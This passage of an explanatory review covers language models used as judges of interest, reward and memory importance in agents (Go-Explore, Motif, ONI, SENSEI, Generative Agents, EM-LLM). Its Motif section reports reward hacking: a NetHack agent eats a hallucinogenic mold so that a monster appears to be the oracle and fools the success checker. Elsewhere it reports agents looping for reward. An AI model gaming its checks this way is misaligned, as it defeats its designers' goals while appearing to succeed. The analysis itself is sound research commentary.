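In BabyAI, the agent sees part of a small grid and follows instructions. Intelligent Go-Explore completed 84% of the hardest tasks, which ask the agent to put one object next to another, while the best competing agent, ReAct, completed 48%. ReAct also uses GPT-4 and writes out its reasoning before each action, but it has no archive. The third test used a cooking game from TextWorld, a collection of text adventures. The agent has to find a recipe, gather and prepare the ingredients, and eat the meal. Intelligent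 Go-Explore succeeded in 92% of games and ReAct in 56%. Today's much stronger models might solve such games without an archive, in which case a judge would help less.

TextWorld also includes a maze of 40 rooms with a coin at least 20 moves from the start, and only Intelligent Go-Explore found the coin. GPT-4 kept returning to rooms with unexplored exits and removed rooms whose exits it had already tried. A simple search program does the same thing, so success in the maze is weak evidence for a humanlike sense of interest.

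The comparison with ReAct also mixes the benefit of an archive with the benefit of a judge. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of state or action with a random one, or kept every new state instead of having GPT-4 filter them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI (hardest tasks) | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all three decisions | 100 | 84 | 92 |
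| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Random state to return to | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Every new state kept | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| All three changes | 61 | 4 | 0 |

GPT-4's choice of actions matters most, but it reflects skill at the game more than a judgment of interest. The filter is the clearest test of that judgment, and removing it lowers performance by 7 points in Game of 24, 20 in BabyAI and 28 in the cooking game. The BabyAI and cooking figures come from only 25 runs per version, so the 20-point drop in BabyAI is a difference of five runs.

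Some of the filter's benefit may come from shorter prompts. In BabyAI, it reduced the archive from an average of about 204 states to about 26, and Lu and colleagues note that filtering limits how much text GPT-4 has to read. The table compares GPT-4's filter only with no filter, and a simple rule, such as dropping near-duplicates, might achieve part of the same gain.

Lu and colleagues tested a version of the original Go-Explore, which favours states the agent has rarely visited. It solved 4% of the BabyAI tasks and none of the cooking games. But it also chose its actions at random, and random actions alone reduce the cooking score to 0. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 picks better states than a rule based on visit counts.

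The lower rows of the table may come from a different model than the top row. According to the appendix, the ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, used the older GPT-3.5, while the top row repeats the main GPT-4 results. If that statement applies to this table, the weaker model explains part of every drop.

Intelligent Go-Explore also works with other models. It solved 98% of the Game of 24 problems with Llama 3 400B and 86% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though with Claude its lead over the best competing agent was not statistically significant. Lu and colleagues compared these models only on Game of 24, where filtering and the choice of state matter least, so the results are little evidence of whether different models share a useful sense of what is interesting.

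All these experiments score success at the task, and nobody asked people which states they would have kept, so the results measure the judge's usefulness rather than its agreement with human interest. Lu and colleagues also hope that a judge will recognise lucky discoveries that no programmer anticipated, but their tests had fixed goals, so the agent got no credit for a discovery that did not help it reach the goal.

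A bad verdict could do more harm here than in OMNI, where the agent still occasionally practises boring tasks. Once GPT-4 rejects a state, the agent can't return to it from the archive. Lu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that finds nothing purple interesting, which would keep the agent from ever exploring purple states. They saw no such bias in their games, but they expect it to be more of a problem in tasks that concern people.

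### Rating research ideas

Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, who worked on Intelligent Go-Explore, also worked on *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which applies similar ideas to science. The system carries out machine-learning research from the first idea to a finished paper. It starts with a small working program, such as one that trains a language model on Shakespeare. A language model then proposes research ideas one at a time, with its earlier ideas included as context. For each idea, it writes a description and an experiment plan, and scores the idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

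The system checks an idea's novelty by searching the web and a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to published work. The experiments partly test feasibility, because an unworkable plan will probably fail. Interestingness is harder to check in this way. The model scores ideas that it has just tried to make interesting, so any mistaken belief about what matters in the field is likely to affect both the idea and its score.

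Lu and colleagues did test another judge in the system, an automated reviewer built on GPT-4o that reads finished papers. They gave it 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and compared its verdicts with the conference's decisions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 65%. Human reviewers scored 66% in an experiment at a different conference. The automated reviewer wrongly rejected a smaller share of good papers than human reviewers did (39% against 52%) but wrongly accepted a larger share of weak ones (31% against 17%).

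This tests agreement with people about the quality of a finished paper, not about how interesting its idea is. The reviewer sees the results and the write-up, and scores qualities such as soundness and presentation. A sound, well-presented paper can still be dull, and a model that scores an idea before any experiment has no results or write-up to judge.

The reviewer's results also show that a model's unadjusted verdicts can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first accepted every paper the conference had accepted, but also 95% of those the conference had rejected. GPT-4o-mini instead rejected 94% of the accepted papers. When the researchers set a suitable passing score for each model, both reached a balanced accuracy of 59%. An interestingness score of 8 out of 10 may likewise mean little until someone has compared the model's scores with people's.

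Closer evidence comes from the variant of AutoDiscovery that guided its search with GPT-4o's judgments of what was interesting instead of Bayesian surprise. People found its results no more interesting than those from the search guided by surprise. However, that variant rated hypotheses about existing datasets, while the AI Scientist rates plans for new experiments.

One of three AI Scientist papers submitted by the system's team later passed peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop, which the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls a first for a paper written entirely by AI. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in *Nature*. Acceptance depends on the idea, the experiments and the writing together, so one accepted paper can't show whether the system's interestingness scores identify interesting ideas. A direct test would carry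 out ideas with high and low scores, then ask researchers who had not seen the scores which results they found interesting.

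## Experiments where a judge's preferences become an agent's reward

Intelligent Go-Explore calls GPT-4 throughout a game, which is affordable when games are short and few. For an agent that takes two billion steps to learn, designers instead collect a sample of the large model's judgments and train a small model to reproduce them, a method called distillation. The small model then supplies an intrinsic reward at every step.

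### How Motif builds its reward

Motif, a 2023 system by Klissarov and colleagues, turns a language model's preferences into a reward for an agent playing NetHack, a game in which the player explores randomly generated dungeon levels that get more dangerous with depth. It works in three phases.

In the first phase, Llama 2 compared messages from the game. To collect these messages, the researchers trained an earlier agent on the game score for a billion steps and saved samples of its play along the way. They drew 500,000 pairs of screens from these recordings and showed Llama 2 only the text message on each screen. The prompt told the model to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the one more likely to bring progress toward the goal of the game. The model could also choose neither.

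In one published example, Llama 2 compared a message about a staircase and a helmet with "It's solid stone." It chose the first message, partly because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. That part of its reasoning is wrong, since the message describes a staircase up, but the choice is still sensible because a helmet is worth having.

In the second phase, a small network learns to give each message *a* a score *r*(*a*) that reproduces these choices. The scores imply a probability that the judge prefers *a* to *b*:

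*P*(*a* ≻ *b*) = e<sup>*r*(*a*)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(*a*)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(*b*)</sup>)

Suppose the staircase scores 1.2 and the stone −0.3. Then e<sup>1.2</sup> is about 3.32 and e<sup>−0.3</sup> is about 0.74, so the probability that the judge prefers the staircase is 3.32/(3.32 + 0.74), or about 82%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 1.5, so scores of 11.2 and 9.7 would also give 82%.

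Training adjusts the scores to make Llama 2's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln *P* of the choice Llama 2 made, which is 0.20 here if it chose the staircase and 1.70 if it chose the stone. An answer of "neither" pulls the two scores together. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how reliably Llama 2 prefers one message, not how much better that message is. If Llama 2 preferred a gold coin to a silver one only slightly but every time, training would push their scores far apart.

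In the third phase, the agent learns to play by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually favouring those that lead to more reward. Its reward can be the judge's score alone, or a weighted sum of that score and a reward from the task.

### Correcting for a judge without memory

Motif doesn't give the agent the raw scores. It first rescales them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a threshold *ε* and a count:

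reward = *r* / *N*³ if *r* ≥ *ε*, and 0 otherwise

Here *N* is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. Klissarov and colleagues set *ε* at the median score, so the lower half of messages earns nothing. This removes some noise from an imperfect judge, but it also means the reward no longer discourages the events the judge scored lowest. Kicking a kitten is one of these events, and it earns 0, the same as a dull event.

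The count matters more. A message with a score of 1.2 gives a reward of 1.2 the first time it appears, 0.15 the second time and 0.0012 the tenth. Its total reward in one game can't exceed about 1.44, however often it appears.

Without this correction, the agent could collect reward forever by opening and closing one door. The judge has no access to the game's history, so it gives "The door opens." the same score the first time and the hundredth. When the researchers removed the count, they saw a similar failure. Llama 2 favours picking up and using armour and weapons, which is good advice for a human player, but the agent's version of the game lacked the necessary actions. The agent went into endless loops, seeking things that it could never do.

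Like a visit count, this is a crude measure of novelty, and it depends on exact wording. Finding three gold pieces and finding four produce different messages, so each earns a full reward. Killing a second newt repeats an earlier message, even if the second fight was much harder.

The count already rewards variety, so Klissarov and colleagues tested whether the judge was needed by giving every message a score of 1 and keeping the count. Like the other methods they compared with Motif, this version didn't significantly improve on training with the game score alone, so the judge's preferences contribute something.

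### What the agents learned

An agent trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the game score. Combining the two rewards raised the score further.

The explanation seems to be that the score is a poor training signal. An agent trained on it rushes downstairs, because new levels bring points and gold, and meets monsters that it is too weak to fight. The agent trained on the judge's reward kills more monsters, gains more experience and lives longer. Every player starts with a pet and earns points for killing it, so the agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. The agent trained on the judge's reward did so in 33.4%, though this figure varied widely between runs.

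Klissarov and colleagues describe this behaviour as closer to human play, and most players would probably agree about the pet. But the researchers did not ask people to compare the messages, so the experiment doesn't measure how often Llama 2's preferences match human ones. They also instructed Llama 2, in the prompt, to prefer agents that raise the score by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. When they removed that instruction, the agent still played well but scored lower.

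Many of the highest-scoring messages describe a door opening, a boulder moving aside or the discovery of a hidden passage. These events are worth little in themselves, but they tend to lead somewhere new. A novelty bonus rewards the agent only once it reaches the new place, and the agent then has to work out which earlier action got it there. A judge that associates opening doors with reaching new places can reward the earlier action directly.

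The same list contains "It's a wall.", which is hard to defend. The researchers also noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer messages.

Motif helped most on tasks that give no reward until the end. On tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained with Motif made substantial progress, while agents trained on the task reward alone, or with an added bonus for novelty, never succeeded. On the easier task of reaching the second level, agents trained with Motif learned faster than those with the novelty bonus but reached a lower final success rate. The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made real progress on it without copying human players. Agents trained with Motif and the task reward succeeded in about 30% of games.

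### Misalignment by composition

The researchers saw that the agent found the oracle while almost never leaving the first level, because it had learned a different way to complete the task.

1. The agent survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse.
3. While the agent hallucinates, other monsters appear to it as characters from elsewhere in the game. It finds a monster and refrains from attacking, even if the monster attacks first.
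4. If the agent survives long enough, the monster at some point looks like the oracle. The program that checks for success looks only at how nearby characters appear, so it declares the task complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where an agent behaves acceptably when it pursues either of two rewards alone but behaves in unwanted ways when it pursues their sum. In the post *wireheading and misalignment by composition on nethack*, D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead researchers, describes the behaviour as wireheading, which means getting a reward by manipulating the signal instead of achieving the goal.

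This behaviour accounts for nearly all of the 30%. The real oracle is never on the first level, so an agent that stays there can succeed only by hallucinating. The result still shows impressive survival and planning, but it doesn't show that the agent could find the oracle.

In a further test, the researchers counted success only when the agent was sober. Motif still solved the task in some games, though less often than before. Nobody could have detected the problem from the success rate alone, but the check was easy to fix once somebody had watched the agent play.

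The size of the rewards helps explain why the agent settled on this trick. Finding the oracle is worth 50 points, which the system multiplies by 10, while it multiplies the judge's rewards by 0.1. One success adds 500, and a new message with a high score of 2 adds only 0.2. Once the agent had found a hallucinated oracle by chance, it could gain far more by repeating the trick than by collecting the judge's rewards. The judge's rewards mattered earlier, because they taught the agent to survive long enough to find one. They may also have encouraged the agent to eat things, because two of the highest-scoring messages are offers to eat a corpse.

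The combination of rewards may not have caused the problem. The task reward was already faulty because it rewarded the appearance of an oracle. An agent trained on that reward alone looked harmless only because it wasn't capable enough to exploit the fault. A commenter on D'Oro's post argues roughly this, saying that the agent found the trick through reinforcement learning and that the judge's reward merely made it more capable. If so, any equally capable agent might find the same trick.

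But the judge's preferences did affect which solution the agent found. With a slightly different prompt for Llama 2, the same combination of rewards produced an agent that went down through the dungeon and looked for the real oracle instead of settling on the loophole, which was still available.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the hallucinating agent among 26 cases in which AI systems found solutions that surprised their developers. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a related problem in training language models, where simply adding an intrinsic reward to the task reward can distort what a model learns. It suggests using one policy to explore and another to perform the task. Separate policies might not have helped here, because a policy trained only on the oracle task would still earn 50 points for a hallucination.

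### The judge's prompt and size

The agent explored the dungeon under one prompt and ate a mold under the other, though the two prompts have almost the same meaning. In the original, Llama 2 is told to analyze two "descriptions" and choose the one most likely to make progress toward the goal. In the reworded version, the descriptions are called "messages", and Llama 2 is told to choose the one most likely to show improvement and to comment on its uncertainty.

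Performance on the score task did not differ significantly between the two prompts. An agent can raise its score in many ways, so it can still do well after a small shift in the judge's preferences. The oracle task has only a few solutions, and a small shift can determine which one the agent finds first.

Larger changes to the prompt had more predictable effects. Klissarov and colleagues compared three judges, each prompted to favour one kind of behaviour, with a judge whose prompt contained no advice about the game. The judge prompted to favour gold led the agent to collect 106% more of it, and the one prompted to favour combat led to 150% more kills. The judge prompted to favour going downstairs increased descents by only 17%. The combat judge followed its prompt so literally that it began to favour attacks on the pet. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov et al., 2025) builds on this steering by creating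 a separate reward for each skill that a person describes, then having a language model write code that combines the skills.

In the original experiments, rewards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led to more success in reaching the third level than rewards from the 13-billion and 7-billion versions. They also led to much more consistent success on the oracle task, but that result is ambiguous. With the original prompt, most success on that task came from hallucination, so the largest judge may simply have produced an agent that was better at exploiting hallucination.

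A later repeat did not find the same effect. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) ran Motif with the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of the newer Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between them on either the score task or the oracle task. The smaller version may already contain enough knowledge of the early part of NetHack, where these agents spend their time.

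One of the original reasons for Motif was that language models played badly when they chose the moves themselves, and that reason has weakened as the models have improved. When Klissarov and colleagues tried this approach in 2023, the model made no progress. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 5.5, playing NetHack directly, had reached a score of 25,822. Speed is still an argument for a distilled reward, since the software behind Motif can process about 20,000 frames per second on one graphics processor and 20 processor cores.

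### ONI: judging while the agent learns

Motif needs a large collection of recorded games before training starts, and its recordings came from an agent that had already learned from the game score. Zheng and colleagues object that this defeats part of the purpose. Nobody can make such recordings for a task without a score, and an agent that has a score to learn from may not need a judge. Motif still worked well after its researchers discarded every pair that included a message from a high-scoring game, which weakens the objection a little, but somebody still has to produce the recordings.

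Zheng and colleagues published the alternative system, ONI, in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2025. It labels the agent's own experience during training. The agent plays hundreds of games at once, sends the latest messages to Llama 3.1 8B on a separate machine, and keeps playing without waiting for the answers. Over two billion steps, which take about 20 hours, the model labels about 810,000 messages, or about one for every 2,500 steps.

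Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the labels into a reward.

- **A lookup table** stores each message that the judge has labelled. A message earns 1 if the judge called it helpful, and 0 if the judge called it unhelpful or hasn't seen it.
- **A classifier** is a small network that learns to predict the label. It can handle new messages that resemble old ones, but it also gives only 1 or 0, so a few coins earn as much as a rare treasure.
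- **A ranking model** learns scores from comparisons, as Motif does, and can therefore give a treasure more than a coin.

The classifier matched Motif on every task except the oracle, without using any recorded games. The ranking model gave no clear advantage over the classifier, and the lookup table did almost as well as the classifier. The same messages recur often in early NetHack, so an agent can learn a lot from remembering which ones are good. But when the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, the lookup table's performance collapsed, while the classifier's hardly changed.

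ONI's lower success rate on the oracle task is hard to interpret because Zheng and colleagues used the original version of the task, which counts a hallucinated oracle as a success. The agents may have been worse at exploring or just worse at using this loophole.

The ranking model was also sensitive to which messages the judge compared. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate messages, the agent failed to learn. Most NetHack screens show no message, so the reward for a blank message affects the agent constantly. Without the duplicates, the blank message was one of about 70,000 entries, so the judge rarely compared it with anything.

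A much simpler reward came close to all of these without using a language model as a judge. It uses a standard table of word meanings to measure how similar the words of a message are to those of a written goal. With the same division by *N*³ that Motif uses, it matched or nearly matched Motif and ONI on the main tasks. Without that division, it never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested. Much of the success therefore comes from the count, so good results on these tasks are weak evidence that a judge understands what matters in the game.

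The difference appeared when the goal required more than matching words. One agent had the goal of collecting gold without killing monsters, and another had the reverse. Since both goals mention gold and monsters, the word-matching reward produced two agents that behaved almost identically. ONI's judge distinguished the two goals, and its agents behaved accordingly.

Labelling during training only partly solves the problem with a fixed judge. ONI's labels cover the situations the agent meets, but the model labels each message only once and without any history, so "You kill the newt!" keeps its label long after the agent has stopped learning anything from killing newts.

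### SENSEI: predicting what the judge would find interesting

Both systems rely on text descriptions from the game, which a robot wouldn't get from its surroundings. SENSEI, the 2025 system by Sancaktar and colleagues, needs no captions because its judge compares images. It uses Motif's method to distil the judge's answers into a reward. The judges were two versions of GPT-4 from 2024. At about $0.002 a comparison, 100,000 pairs cost about $200.

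SENSEI's agent also has a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. Sancaktar and colleagues train it to predict the judge's score as well, so the agent can estimate how interesting a situation would be before reaching it. Motif's reward model, by contrast, can only score a message that has already appeared.

SENSEI uses uncertainty instead of dividing by a count, because pictures rarely repeat exactly. Eight small networks predict what will happen next, and the agent earns a bonus where their predictions differ. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience and the networks begin to agree. In principle it also shrinks for random static, because the networks should converge on the same average prediction.

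The agent changes the balance between the two rewards as it plays. In one of the test games, it gives the judge's score a weight of 1 and the uncertainty bonus a weight of 0.1 until it reaches a situation that scores in the top 10%. It then changes the weights to 0.3 for the judge's score and 1 for the bonus, so it goes somewhere interesting and then tries things it hasn't tried before.

An experiment with a locked chest shows why the agent needs both the judge's score and an uncertainty bonus. The agent had to find a key, carry it to the chest and open it, which ended the game. When the judge's score was the only reward, the agent brought the key to the chest and stayed there. GPT-4 had rated standing at a chest with a key as interesting, so the agent earned a reward for every moment it stayed, and opening the chest would have ended those rewards. A person finds that moment interesting because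 of what could happen next, which the reward did not capture. With the uncertainty bonus added, the agent opened the chest far more often.

SENSEI also found more keys and unlocked more doors than Plan2Explore, a method that uses uncertainty alone. In a simulation of a robot arm at a desk, SENSEI interacted more with most of the objects, while Plan2Explore mainly stretched the arm. The robot results come from only three runs per method.

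GPT-4 was a noisy judge of these pictures. In the robot experiment, Sancaktar and colleagues had it compare every pair twice, from two camera angles, and discarded the pairs where its answers differed, about 30% of the 200,000. The disagreement may come partly from using a different version of GPT-4 for each angle and partly from objects that only one camera could see. But the researchers had selected the pairs to contrast interesting and uninteresting behaviour, which should have made the choice easier.

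Irrelevant details could also interfere with the judging. In the dungeon games, GPT-4 sometimes refused to answer, apparently because the hero's horned helmet looked demonic, so the researchers replaced the hero with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

### What the prompts asked for

Researchers often describe all three systems as using a model's sense of what is interesting, but their prompts asked for different things.

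| System | What the judge saw | What the prompt asked | What the prompt told the judge to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Two messages | Which is more likely to bring progress toward the goal? | Killing monsters, collecting gold, going downstairs |
| ONI (lookup table and classifier) | One message | Is it helpful for progress toward the goal? | The same |
| SENSEI, dungeon games | Two images and a note of any key held | Which is more interesting and useful? | Finding and collecting items, exploring new rooms |
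| SENSEI, robot | Two images | Which shows more interesting behaviour? | Holding or moving objects, stacking them |
| SENSEI, robot with a general prompt | Two images | Which shows more interesting behaviour? | Whatever GPT-4o had itself suggested |

Progress and interest often coincide, but not always. The tenth key in the dungeon might make a person stop and wonder, but someone asked only about progress could reasonably ignore it. ONI's prompt goes further and specifies that a message does not count as helpful merely because it is informative, which excludes much of what people find interesting. Motif and ONI are therefore evidence that a language model can recognise useful events in a famous game, but they provide little evidence about how well it judges what is interesting.

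SENSEI's main prompts ask GPT-4 about interest but also define what counts as interesting. The definition for the robot is a list that closely resembles rules the researchers wrote by hand as an ideal judge, and they used those same rules to select the pairs that GPT-4 compared. The rules were a better judge than GPT-4 for this desk, since the agent interacted with more objects when they replaced it.

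The version with a general prompt comes closest to asking the model openly what is interesting. Sancaktar and colleagues showed GPT-4o a picture of the desk and asked what would be useful and interesting for the agent to explore. The model suggested grasping objects, pressing buttons to see what they did, stacking blocks and sorting things by colour. With this answer in its context, it then compared the images. The agent trained on these preferences interacted with the objects about as often as the one whose judge had received the researchers' list.

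## Judges that decide which events an agent remembers

The record of events in an agent's long-term memory soon grows too long to fit in a model's prompt, so the designer needs a rule for choosing which events to include. A judge's verdict on an event helps determine whether the agent recalls it, and can still have this effect days later.

### The importance score in Generative Agents

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town with 25 characters who plan their days, talk to one another and remember what happened. Each character is an agent run by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and stores its experiences as English sentences.

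Whenever a character stores an event, a separate call to the model rates how poignant the event is likely to be. The prompt describes 1 as purely mundane, like brushing teeth, and 10 as extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. The system saves the rating as the event's importance.

Poignancy is emotional weight, so the rating is closer to salience than to interestingness. For example, the tenth key in the dungeon is puzzling but has little emotional weight.

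When a character has to act, the system gives every stored memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the character last retrieved the memory. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The system rescales each of the three quantities so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, then adds them with equal weight. It puts as many of the highest-scoring memories into the prompt as will fit.

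Suppose a character runs into her friend Sam, and the prompt has room for one memory of him.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week, Sam said he was moving abroad | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| This morning, Sam bought a coffee | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| The same coffee, with an inflated rating | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

With the first two scores, she asks about the move. If the judge inflates the importance of the coffee above 0.4, she asks about the coffee instead. If the stored ratings run from 1 to 10, inflating it to 0.5 means rating the coffee 5 instead of about 3.

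Only uneven errors have this effect. If the judge adds two points to every rating, the rescaling cancels the change and the ranking stays the same. But because of the rescaling, one dramatic event can change how much all the other ratings count. If a character's ratings run from 2 to 4, a one-point difference in rating changes the score by 0.5. Once the character stores an event rated 10, the same difference changes the score by only 0.125.

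The ratings also trigger reflection when their sum over recent events exceeds 150. The model reads the character's 100 latest memories, proposes three questions about them, retrieves memories that bear on each question and draws conclusions, such as that a student is dedicated to his research. The character stores these conclusions as new memories. In practice, characters reflected two or three times a day. The sum uses the original ratings, so a uniform error does matter here. With an average rating of 2, a character reflects after about 75 events, and with an average of 4, after about 38.

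### What the ablations tested

Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. The full system scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without access to reflections, 25.6 without reflections or plans, and 21.2 without any stored memories. People who played the characters after watching a replay of their lives scored 23.0.

None of these versions removed the importance score alone. The results show that memories and reflections make the characters more believable, but not that the poignancy ratings help choose the right memories. The ratings may not be a good trigger for reflection either, since reflecting after every 50 events might work as well. The characters sometimes failed to recall what they needed. One told the interviewer that he hadn't been following the local election much, even though he had heard that a neighbour was running.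 Any of the three parts of the score could have caused that failure.

### Whether the ratings match people's

In *Towards the "Digital Me"*, Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues (2025) designed a chatbot to stand in for a particular person and had GPT-4o rate the importance of that person's memories from 0 to 10. To compare GPT-4o with human judges, they gave 73 people the same background information and asked them to rate 22 example memories from the person's point of view. GPT-4o's ratings fell within one standard deviation of the human average.

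If human ratings follow a bell curve, only about two-thirds of them fall that close to the average, so GPT-4o did better than many individual raters would. But the test allows errors large enough to change what an agent recalls. If the standard deviation is 2 points on a scale of 0 to 10, a judge can still pass after rating one memory 2 points too high and another 2 points too low. Those errors shift the gap between the two memories by 4 points, or 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is twice the gap between the coffee and the move. The test also compares only ratings, and people can forget events they call important.

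### How later systems define importance

Several later systems still use a model to rate memories but change what it rates. In *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, the model rates how significant each memory is. In Mesa-LLM, a software library for simulated agents, it rates how much an event contributes to the agent's task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model is also given the five most recent memories, so it has some chance of detecting repetition. The library's code does not yet calculate relevance, so it ranks memories by importance and recency alone, regardless of what the agent is doing.

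*SF-AMS* (2026), a memory system for chatbots, splits importance into five weighted criteria: lasting facts about the user (30%), relevance to the user's identity (25%), frequency of use (20%), timeliness (15%) and emotional intensity (10%). In Generative Agents, emotion is the whole rating. The frequency score depends on whether the information comes up in multiple conversations, but the prompt includes only one exchange, so the judge has to guess.

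In Generative Agents, a memory with a low rating can still come back if it is relevant enough. A mistaken rating matters more when a system uses the ratings to delete memories, because a deleted memory cannot come back. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists two systems, TiM and MemTool, that decide what to forget based on a model's judgment of importance.

Other designers don't use a language model to judge importance. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) calculates it from the type of memory, how recent it is and how often the agent has used it. *MEMOIR* (2026) objects that the rating in Generative Agents never changes, and replaces it with a running statistic updated as the system uses its memories. This avoids a model call for every event, but a new memory has no record of use.

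### Whether the ratings are useful

A judge that rates events as they are stored has to predict what the agent will need later. In *Learning What to Remember*, Chen and Cheng (2026) measured how hard this prediction is, though they did not use a judge. They used 479 long chat histories, each with a later question whose answer depends on a few marked messages. Their program had to choose 30% of the messages in each history to keep, without seeing the question. The table gives the share of the needed messages that it kept.

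| Rule for choosing what to keep | Needed messages kept |
|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 30% |
| Emotional intensity | 20% |
| Recency | 37% |
| Relevance to the user | 52% |
| Four cues with equal weights | 66% |
| Four cues with learned weights | 77% |

Emotional intensity alone did worse than chance, yet it received one of the largest learned weights, so it seems to help only in combination with other cues. Chen and Cheng measured emotion with a simple text-analysis program. A language model's poignancy ratings might do better, but the result is still a reason to doubt that poignancy alone identifies the facts a user will ask about. Selecting messages only by their similarity to the later question kept 98% of the needed ones, so most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the question in advance.

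In a different paper called *Learning What to Remember*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a system on records of which memories had later supplied answers. The system kept more of the needed evidence than scoring in the style of Generative Agents, especially when storage was tight. Kang and colleagues argue that a fixed importance rating captures general salience instead of a memory's value for a particular question. But their comparison tests the whole scoring formula, so it doesn't isolate the rating's effect either.

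*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) tested an adapted version of the formula on coding agents that used Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than GPT-3.5. It gave importance a weight of 2, relevance 3 and recency 0.5. Over eight tasks, the agent made 198 model calls for its own work, and the ratings required another 285. The agent with ratings repeated slightly fewer of its earlier actions than an agent that discarded its oldest material first, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The agent with ratings took longer on all eight tasks. The experiment had no valid measure of whether the agents fixed the code, and eight tasks are too few to rule out a real benefit.

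A model's scores can also be too high in ways that are hard to correct. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that store past attempts at tasks along with a model's grade of how useful each one is. The grades are inflated by different amounts for different memories, so no single correction can fix them all. In the example with Sam, a rule that lowers every importance score of 0.5 to 0.2 would correct the score for the coffee memory, but it would also lower the scores of memories that deserved 0.5.

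An agent can judge memories when it needs them instead of predicting which ones it will need. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) tested judges that decide whether any stored memory is worth bringing up now. With 2,048 stored memories and an explicit question, a judge with 14 billion parameters brought up the right memory 28% of the time, compared with 17% to 22% for the best similarity-based methods. With only eight stored memories, the judge was too cautious and found 37%, while a similarity method found 83%. The judge reads only a shortlist, so it can't bring up a memory that the shortlist leaves out. In the large store, the right memory was missing from the top five candidates in about a third of cases.

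### EM-LLM: dividing experience by prediction error

An agent can also choose what to remember using a language model's prediction error, which requires no rating prompt. As the model reads, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the error is available without extra computation. *What Deserves Memory* (2025) uses this kind of error to identify what an agent should keep, on the grounds that anything predictable is redundant.

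EM-LLM, which Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, uses prediction error to divide a long text into events. It marks a possible boundary at token *x*<sub>t</sub> when

−log *P*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens) > *μ* + *γσ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the surprise over a recent stretch of text, and *γ* sets how strict the test is. Suppose recent surprise averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and *γ* is 1. A token then has to exceed 5, which with natural logarithms means a probability below about 0.7%. The threshold moves with the text, so a passage full of rare words doesn't produce a boundary at every word. Fountas and colleagues call the measure Bayesian surprise, but the formula is ordinary surprise.

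In the fuller versions of EM-LLM, a second step moves the boundaries so that tokens within an event have similar internal representations. The model later retrieves the events most similar to what it is processing, and can also retrieve their neighbours. Unlike a poignancy rating, prediction error determines where one memory ends and the next begins. It doesn't determine which memories are kept, because EM-LLM stores the whole text.

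Fountas and colleagues compared EM-LLM with InfLLM, a similar method that cuts text into blocks of fixed size. They used five small open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, average scores were 0.2 to 1.8 points higher with EM-LLM than with InfLLM. The largest gain was in finding a particular passage, where Mistral scored 84 with EM-LLM and 64 with InfLLM.

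EM-LLM also beat a version of Llama 3.1 that read the entire text at once, by 51.6 to 39.3. But that lead comes from four of the 15 tasks, on which the full-text version did very badly. On one of them, classifying questions, it scored 4.5 against EM-LLM's 71.5. A score that low may reflect a problem with answer format more than with memory. On the other 11 tasks, the full-text version scored about one point higher on average.

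### Agreement with human event boundaries

Fountas and colleagues tested whether EM-LLM divides experience into events as people do, using data from earlier studies in which people listened to podcasts and marked where one event ended and another began. Their measure was roughly how far one set of boundaries would have to move to match another. Boundaries based on surprise were closer to the human ones than boundaries at fixed intervals, which were farther away than random ones.

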